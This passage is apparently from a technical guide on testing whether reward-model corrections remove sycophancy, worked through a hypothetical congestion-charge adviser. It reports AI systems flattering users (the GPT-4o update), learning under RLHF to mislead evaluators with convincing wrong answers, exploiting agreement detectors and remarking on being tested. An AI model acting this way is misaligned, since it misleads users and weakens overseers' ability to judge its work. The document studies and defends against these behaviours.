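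Showing that two methods are equally good takes more data than showing that one meets the margin, because both methods' estimates contain chance error. In paired comparisons, showing that two methods differ by less than 5 points takes about 1,710 independent comparisons per method, twice the number needed to rule out a preference of 55 to 45.

### Why adjusting for stated views leaves some bias

Adjustment can fail even when the statistical model is right, because people's answers don't perfectly reflect what they believe. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in belief. The rest is noise, for example from a misread question.

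Suppose that ratings of the brief for the charge rise by 0.5 for each step up a scale of real support, and that stated support has a reliability of 0.7. The noise blurs the relationship, so when the testers estimate the effect from stated support, they find

0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

This correction subtracts 0.35 from a rating for each step of stated support. Stated support rises by one step on average when real support rises by one step, so the correction removes 0.35 of the effect and leaves 0.15. In log-odds, an effect of 0.15 would be within the 0.20 margin for training at β = 1 but above the 0.10 margin at β = 2.

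The testers won't see the remaining 0.15 if they check the corrected ratings against the same answers, since that check always gives exactly zero. Comparing methods this way is also unfair, because noise in the recorded views makes every method look somewhat better than it is but makes adjustment look perfect.

The testers can find the missing part by asking about the charge again on another day. If the errors in the two answers are independent, the correlation between the answers estimates the reliability. The corrected ratings will rise by about 0.105 for each step of the second answer, and dividing by the reliability of 0.7 gives 0.15.

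They could divide the adjustment by the reliability, since 0.35 / 0.7 gives the full effect of 0.5. But this requires a good estimate of the reliability. If they estimate it at 0.6, they will subtract 0.58 and overcorrect by 0.08. It is safer to ask several questions and average the answers. Using four equally reliable questions would raise the reliability to 0.90 and leave an effect of about 0.05.

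A yes-or-no question has the same problem. In an evenly split panel, recording 8% of people on the wrong side leaves as much bias as a reliability of 0.7.

### Choosing how strong the correction should be

Many corrections have a setting for their strength, and the best setting depends on how much of the variation in the ratings is bias and how much is noise. Wang and colleagues developed a way to choose it from the ratings themselves. They were concerned with students who rate a course higher when they get better grades, and with researchers who rate a review higher when it recommends accepting their paper. They treat each rating as

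rating = quality + bias + noise

and assume that the testers know only the order of the biases, for example that students with an A are biased at least as favourably as students with a B. For the brief in favour of the charge, the order would run from its strongest opponents to its strongest supporters.

Their method looks for the qualities and biases that minimise

sum of squared noise + w × sum of squared biases

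where w is a weight of zero or more, and the biases must follow the known order. At w = 0, the method blames bias for as much of the variation as the order allows. As w grows, the estimated biases shrink, and in the limit the method simply averages the ratings. For given estimates of quality, w = 1 makes the biases half as large as w = 0.

To choose w, they use *cross-validation*, which tests each setting on ratings that played no part in the estimate. For the congestion panel, the steps would be:

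1. Sort the ratings of each brief by the evaluator's stance and pair up neighbours. Put one of each pair in a training set and the other in a validation set, at random.
2. For each candidate value of w, estimate the qualities and biases from the training set.
3. Predict each rating in the validation set from the brief's estimated quality and the bias of the nearest training ratings in the order.
4. Choose the w with the smallest average squared error.

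If w is too small, the estimated biases include noise from the training ratings that neighbouring evaluators don't share, so the predictions get worse. If w is too large, the predictions leave out real bias.

In simulations with 17 candidate values, the procedure most often chose w = 0 when the ratings contained only bias, and the plain average when they contained only noise. When they contained both, it chose values in between, but was noticeably less accurate than the best fixed value. Another simulation used the real grade distribution of ten sessions of a statistics course at Indiana University. The correction worked better with 13 grades than with only pass and fail, which suggests testers should record how strongly evaluators support or oppose the charge.

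The method did badly when the ratings contained only noise and every student in one course ranked below every student in the next. It would also do badly if only opponents rated one brief and only supporters rated the other, because it could wrongly treat a difference in quality, or noise, as bias.

Cross-validation finds the correction strength that best predicts the panel's ratings, which doesn't guarantee that the remaining agreement effect is small. Wang and colleagues tested it only on simulated ratings, and their proofs cover the cases with only bias or only noise. They warn that users must check the assumed order separately. A correction tuned this way should therefore go through the same known-answer and placebo tests as any other.

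*One Bias After Another* shows how much the best correction strength can vary between reward models. The researchers corrected a preference for confident answers by removing a direction from each model's internal representations, at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times full strength. They measured the correlation between the stated confidence that a reward model preferred and whether its chosen answer was correct, where higher is better.

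| Reward model | No correction | Half | Full | One and a half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Applying the correction at full strength doubled the correlation for the first model and cut it by more than half for the other two. A developer who tuned the correction on the first model and reused that setting on the others would have lowered their correlations.

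### One correction on five reward models

The same researchers applied their method to several biases, and their results show that a correction can work for one bias and fail for another. Without a correction, the five models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of the cases they otherwise got right. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, agreed with 63% of wrong suggestions and 60% of right ones, so its agreement was no use for judging whether a suggestion was right. Skywork-Qwen-8B did best, agreeing with 24% of wrong suggestions and 96% of right ones.

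The table shows the effect of removing the agreement direction. Each figure is an average of the published results for four sets of questions, weighted equally. Useful agreement means accepting a user's right answer to a question that the model gets wrong on its own.

| Reward model | Agreement with wrong answers | Useful agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
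| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

Harmful agreement, meaning agreement with wrong answers, fell by 5.5 points on average, while useful agreement fell by 24 points. Harmful agreement fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and useful agreement also fell in all 17. The correction reduced both kinds of agreement without making the models better at telling them apart.

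The researchers found a likely reason when they trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the classifier scored 0.84 to 1.00 at separating long answers from short ones, but only 0.49 to 0.77 at separating harmful from useful agreement. A method that removes a single direction can't remove harmful agreement and keep useful agreement if the model represents the two in nearly the same way.

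Length bias was easier to correct. For each of a set of school mathematics questions, the researchers compared a wrong answer with a concise right answer and with a right answer of nearly 500 words. DeBERTa picked the right answer 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was long. The four newer models were 8 to 25 points less accurate when the right answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and the researchers conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias. Removing the length direction reduced the newer models' accuracy gaps to between 3 and 6 points.

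For DeBERTa, the same correction cut accuracy from 84% to 47% when the right answer was long. The 84% came from a preference for length, since the model did no better than chance when the right answer was concise. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have mistaken the drop for damage.

The researchers also checked whether the corrections for length, position and expressed uncertainty harmed the models' general judgement. They used a *non-inferiority test*, a one-sided equivalence test, to rule out a drop in accuracy of more than 5 percentage points. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, average accuracy was 70.1% without a correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% with one, and every correction passed (p < 0.001).

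The researchers chose a limit of 5 points because the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard are about that far apart. This limit is generous, since a correction could move a model from first place to fifth and still nearly pass. The average can also hide larger losses in single models, although the largest fall from any of these corrections was only about 2 points. The test didn't cover the agreement correction, even though that correction's loss of useful agreement suggests that the test was most needed there.

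### Passing the fitted statistic and failing in selection

Developers usually fit a correction to one statistic, so the corrected ratings look good on that statistic whether or not the correction works elsewhere. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 briefs, half about traffic and half about shops. It gives traffic briefs 1 point more than shop briefs, whatever they recommend, and adds 0.6 points to any brief that agrees with the reader. If 20% of the traffic briefs and 80% of the shop briefs agree with their readers, the agreeing and disagreeing briefs have the same average score overall. But best-of-N selection compares briefs that answer the same question, and in those comparisons the agreeing briefs always score 0.6 points higher.

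*One Bias After Another* reports results for a length correction by Huang and co-authors, which uses the relationship between length and reward across all prompts together. On general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, so it worked on the measure it was designed to improve. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, however, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction.

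On mathematics questions, the reward models' best-of-64 choices were right 62.1% of the time without a correction, 61.2% with Huang's and 62.8% with the researchers' own, which removes the length direction. This gain is weak evidence for their method, because nearly all of it came from DeBERTa.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The scores from two corrected reward models can match on every test brief but differ on the briefs that a trained adviser would write. Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by what happens after optimisation.

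| True quality of the answers | No other superficial feature changes | Another superficial feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success, but contaminated |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution of one bias for another |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues use "overcorrection" to mean any loss of quality without a new bias, which is broader than a negative Δ. Substitution, in which a new bias replaces the old one, happens because superficial features are often correlated. If a developer stops rewarding agreement, the adviser may gain the same reward by sounding more confident. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published corrections and found that none came with the evidence needed to rule out substitution.

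To compare corrections, they recommend using best-of-N selection or training, with answers from at least two different models, and tracking several features at once. The congestion testers could use each corrected reward model to pick the best of 64 briefs on every question, then record how often the winning briefs agree with the reader, how long and how confident they are, and whether their factual claims are right. The questions should differ from those used to fit the corrections.

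### Human preferences as a benchmark

When there is no answer key, developers sometimes judge a corrected reward model by whether it agrees with people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to increase it, and the researchers used 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

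Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated skew and miscalibration. *Skew* is how often a model prefers the answer with more of the feature, and it should match how often people do. *Miscalibration* is how often the model and the human majority pick different answers from the same pair. Both are needed because a model could prefer the flattering answer in half of the pairs, as people do, and still disagree with the human majority on every pair.

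The researchers trained four reward models further on new examples in which a good answer beat a worse one with the unwanted feature added. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest drops on vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1). But miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, because the models already preferred flattering answers less often than people did. With 100 pairs per feature, changes of 4 or 5 points could also be due to chance. The average improved even though the correction may have made the models worse on sycophancy, the feature closest to prior agreement.

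Human preferences are a reasonable benchmark for correcting a bias toward jargon, which reward models may favor more than people do, but a poor one for agreement, because the preference for agreement comes from people. A reward model with a perfect correction would sometimes disagree with a biased majority, so its miscalibration against human preferences could rise.

Majority voting makes the benchmark worse when the raters share a bias. If each rater picks the brief they agree with over an equally good one 60% of the time, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time. For the congestion briefs, testers could use raters with no view on the charge, or ratings made before the evaluators learned the conclusion, as Celniker did.

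### Corrections tested on people

Most experiments on people compare one correction with none, and the materials and participants differ between experiments, so we can't use their results to rank the methods. They can show whether a correction works on everyone. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan (2024) tested asking people to justify their judgement, a common correction that is easy to apply.

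They showed 889 Danish city councillors and 2,109 members of the public a table of results for two providers of care for the elderly. One provider had satisfied 83.0% of its users and the other 74.7%, but readers had to work out these rates from raw numbers. When the providers were called A and B, people's politics had no clear effect on their answers. Other participants learned that one provider was municipal and the other private, a contested distinction in Danish politics. Some of these participants also had to write an argument for their answer that they could use in a discussion with someone who disagreed. The table gives the estimated chance of a right answer for people who found the result least and most welcome.

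| Group | Least welcome result | Most welcome result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification | 47% | 81% | 34 points |
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification | 44% | 98% | 54 points |

When members of the public had to justify their answers, the gap shrank by a third, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.09). Among councillors, the same requirement increased the gap by half, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. A developer who had tested the correction only on the public would have expected it to help.

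The councillors weren't careless. In a separate experiment with information about schools, those who had to justify their answer spent 21% longer reading the figures. Longer reading time is therefore a poor sign that a correction is working, because people can use the extra time to build a case for the answer they prefer.

The increase in bias came from councillors with at least five years in office, and the requirement had no effect on those elected the year before. Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn to defend consistent positions because voters punish them for changing their minds. They did not design the experiment to test this, but the most politically interested members of the public didn't react as the councillors did, so political interest alone is less likely to explain the result.

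*The Role of Evidence in Politics*, a related study by Baekgaard and co-authors, found that giving Danish politicians more information made them rely more on their prior attitudes, according to PoliSciData.

If the city wants councillors or campaigners on its congestion panel, testers should therefore run the comparison separately for them. Such groups are small. Denmark had 2,445 city councillors in all, and testers would need more than 10,000 judgements to show that two corrections leave councillors with agreement effects within 5 points of each other. Each councillor would have to judge many briefs, and the testers would have to allow for the repeated ratings.

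## Repeating the check after a model has been trained

The tests so far use advice written before training. Training changes the adviser, so a correction can pass all of these tests and still produce an adviser that flatters its readers.

Suppose that 1 in 200 of the congestion adviser's briefs opens by praising the reader's concern for local shops (this and the adviser's other figures below are invented). The panel sees too few of these briefs for the opening to affect Δ. If the reward model scores them 3 points higher than the rest, training at β = 2 multiplies their odds by e^6, about 400, and they become about two thirds of the adviser's briefs.

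During training, a model can also learn to agree in ways that the correction missed. Shapira and colleagues point out that an answer can endorse a reader's view through selective framing, which is hard to tell from neutrality. They add that a model trained against an imperfect detector of agreement may exploit the detector's errors. For example, if the developer penalises recommendations that match the reader's view, the adviser may recommend nothing and put the reader's favourite argument first.

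Test items can also leak. Good results on the testers' questions show little once developers have trained on them. An adviser that can search the web may also find the answers online. Anthropic reports in the changelog of its Claude Opus 4.6 system card that an improved detection method flagged 11 unintended solutions in a test of web research. When the company reran those problems with the leaks removed, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The leaks made little difference there, but they could matter a great deal if the city has posted its traffic counts online.

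### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

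Adding a signal can make training increase agreement instead of reducing it. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.2 lower than others, and user feedback scores them 0.6 higher. With the primary signal alone, training at β = 5 cuts agreement from 50% to 27%. If user feedback gets 30% of the weight, the combined gap is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.04, and agreement rises to 55%. Testers who checked only the primary signal would miss this, so they need to repeat the check whenever the mix of signals changes.

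OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, which included thumbs ratings. The user trial therefore probably had the same bias that it should have exposed in the reward.

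OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some users, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

Developers' 2026 documents describe some checks of this kind. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy is markedly lower than in Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, are slightly more common. Reporting both is useful because a rise in wet blanket responses can be a sign of overcorrection. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies which alignment evaluations OpenAI built after training, and warns that observing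 no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

These measures overlap only partly with the prior-agreement effect. For example, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presents an automated test of whether a model analyses opposing political views with equal depth and quality. An adviser that flattered supporters and opponents of the charge equally might do well on this test.

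### Whether training makes wrong answers harder to spot

Training on human approval may also make advice harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. A reward model, trained either on ratings for the same task or on Chatbot Arena votes, scored the answers. The programs were rewarded for passing their two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code.

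They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
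| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column counts only questions that both versions got wrong, so it doesn't depend on which questions the trained model failed. On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

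In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question how realistic this training was. They found that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passages. Being correct could not earn the model reward, so it could only learn to sound correct. When they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only the setting with the Chatbot Arena reward model and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

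*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real evaluators have no time to check long texts.

The critique weakens the paper as evidence about ordinary training on questions with checkable answers. The critique matters less for policy advice, where the reward model seldom has anything to check a brief against. The congestion developer should therefore give the traffic study and the accounts, as well as the brief, to both the adviser and the reward model.

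*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the trained model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

None of these experiments compared evaluators who already agreed with an answer to those who didn't, so they don't show whether training increases the prior-agreement effect. But they do show why testers can't assume that a panel will judge the trained adviser's briefs as well as it judged the old ones.

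### Agreement that passes through neutral data

A trained adviser can become more agreeable even if the ratings contain no preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found this in the published training pipeline of the open model OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenged each right answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?". The model gave up its right answer 12% of the time before one stage of training and 32% after.

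That stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one in the same test.

A language model found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time (a log-odds of about −2.1). From the pairs alone, a tester would conclude that training on them should reduce sycophancy.

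Blank and colleagues explain the result by what DPO rewards. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the pairs is

reward of an answer = ln(probability that the first model writes it / probability that the second does)

Training pushes the student towards whatever the first teacher model does more often, including behaviour that none of the training pairs shows. To test this, researchers trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The student gave in 35% of the time with the original teachers and 0.6% of the time when the researchers swapped the teachers' roles.

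Removing up to 60,000 pairs that a leading method had identified as the most likely cause did not reduce sycophancy. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full effect. Six other methods that train on preferred and rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, but training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase.

The congestion panel could pass on sycophancy in the same way, even if it had no agreement bias. Suppose it prefers briefs from the more capable of two models, and that model gives in to users 30% of the time, while the other does so 5% of the time. If the more capable model wrote 80% of the preferred briefs and 20% of the rejected ones, the writers' average rate of giving in would be 25% for the preferred briefs and 10% for the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues suggest taking both answers from models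 with similar rates, and the simplest way is to have one model write both briefs in each pair.

The student models all had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the only behaviour tested was giving up a right answer under pressure. Nobody yet knows whether a tendency to recommend what a reader wants passes to a student as easily.

The effect of training also depends on the starting model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied the same five training methods to two versions of one model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% in the basic version and fell by 0.2% in the version already trained to follow instructions. A developer who moves the congestion ratings to a new starting model should therefore run the whole check again.

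### The check on the trained adviser

The testers need both the starting adviser and the trained one, so that they can compare the two on the same new questions:

1. Write new items and keep them away from everyone who handles training data. Use each batch for one decision, then retire it.
2. Give both advisers every question twice, once from a user who supports the charge and once from a user who opposes it, with nothing else changed.
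3. Record how often each adviser's brief agrees with the user.
4. Mix both advisers' briefs without labels and have the panel accept or reject their claims, with the correction in place.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for advisers trained at several levels of optimisation pressure, including one above the planned level.

OpenAI similarly built a test from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months, because GPT-6 Astra might have seen older ones. The congestion testers could use the latest unpublished sensor counts and questions that are still open but will be resolved later. Keeping a few old items would help detect leaks. If the starting adviser gets 70% right on both old and new questions, while the trained one gets 90% on the old and 72% on the new, training has probably included the old ones.

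The requests should look like real ones, because Anthropic reports that remarks about being tested appear significantly more often in Claude Sonnet 5's output than in that of earlier models. A request that says "I oppose the charge" and then asks an exam question is easy to recognise as a test. Testers can take real requests and change only the words that reveal the user's view.

The congestion testers should also test longer conversations. Anthropic has newer models continue conversations that older models sometimes handled badly. In this test, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 only 36%. Anthropic notes that this measures whether a model can recover from a bad start, not how it behaves from the beginning, so the testers also need conversations that the new model handles from the first turn.

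For step 3, let A be the share of briefs recommending the charge to supporters, and B the share recommending it to opponents. The share of congenial advice is

1/2 + (A − B) / 2

An adviser that recommends the charge to everyone scores 50% for congenial advice, because it agrees with one side and contradicts the other. Suppose A and B, the shares of briefs that recommend the charge to its supporters and to its opponents, are both 55% before training and are 70% and 46% afterwards. Congenial advice has risen from 50% to 62%, although the overall share of briefs for the charge has risen only from 55% to 58%.

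This measure covers only the recommendation. To find subtler agreement, testers can show each brief to people who have not seen the request and ask them to guess whether the user supported or opposed the charge. If they are right much more than half the time, the adviser is tailoring its briefs to the user's view, even if nobody can name the feature responsible.

For step 4, the panel might produce these acceptance rates:

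| | Starting adviser | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial right (CR) | 80% | 84% |
| Congenial wrong (CW) | 40% | 58% |
| Uncongenial right (UR) | 80% | 80% |
| Uncongenial wrong (UW) | 40% | 44% |
| Agreement effect, right advice | 0 | +4 |
| Agreement effect, wrong advice | 0 | +14 |
| Discrimination, congenial advice | 40 | 26 |
| Discrimination, uncongenial advice | 40 | 36 |

The correction worked on the old briefs but does not work on the new ones. The same people judged both, so the change comes from the advice. The trained adviser's mistakes are more convincing, especially to readers who already agree with them. A good adviser makes few mistakes, so testers need to include hard questions. For CW and UW, they should use only questions that both advisers got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did.

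Step 5 is necessary because, as the earlier example with rare high scorers showed, a result at one pressure is a poor guide to another. Suppose the testers find the following:

| β | Congenial advice | Right answers on new items | Panel's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting adviser) | 50% | 70% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 51% | 74% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 53% | 76% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 64% | 75% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 81% | 69% | 5.9 |

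A tester who assumed a constant Δ would predict 55% congenial advice at β = 5 from the result at β = 1, well below the 64% found. The panel's rating keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would choose the worst adviser in the table.

### Decision rules for the congestion adviser

The developer should write down the rules before seeing any results. The rules apply only if the placebo and added-bias tests worked, and an inconclusive result counts as a failure.

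| What the testers find | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| At the planned β, Δ and the share of congenial advice are within their limits, and the panel still tells right from wrong advice | Use the ratings |
| This holds only at a lower β, or only with a penalty for agreement | Train with the lower β or the penalty, then check again |
| Ratings of factual claims pass, but ratings of recommendations fail | Train only on claims that records can settle |
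| Ratings of factual claims fail too, or the panel can no longer tell right from wrong advice | Reject the ratings |

Suppose the planned β is 5 and the limit on congenial advice is 55%. The adviser in the last example fails at 64%, so the developer would consider β = 2, where the share is 53%. With 1,000 independent briefs, the upper end of the 90% interval is 55.6%, so the adviser still fails. With 2,000, it is 54.8%, and the adviser passes. Briefs are easy to generate, so the larger sample is practical, but repeated briefs on the same question are not independent. The developer should also confirm the result on a new batch of items, because they chose β = 2 after seeing that it did well on this one.

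A penalty has to suit the β used in training, and it depends on a detector that can recognise agreement in the briefs the adviser writes after training. Testers should have people label a sample of those briefs and compare their labels with the detector's. They should also count discouraging or contrary briefs, since too strong a penalty makes the adviser disagree with everyone.

Restricting the signal is a suitable response when a correction leaves 0.2 points of bias on known-answer items and 0.9 on policy briefs. The developer can reward the adviser for matching the sensor counts, the accounts and the list of exemptions, and leave out ratings of whether the charge is worth having. The adviser could still mislead with true statements, for example by reporting only correct figures but mentioning lost trade in 80% of its briefs to opponents and 40% of those to supporters. Testers should therefore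 compare which true facts each side receives.

If the ratings fail on factual claims as well, a lower β would only slow the damage. If the city rejects the ratings, it is left with the starting adviser, which may flatter people too. The testers already know that adviser's share of congenial advice from step 3, and if the share is above the limit, the city should not use it either.
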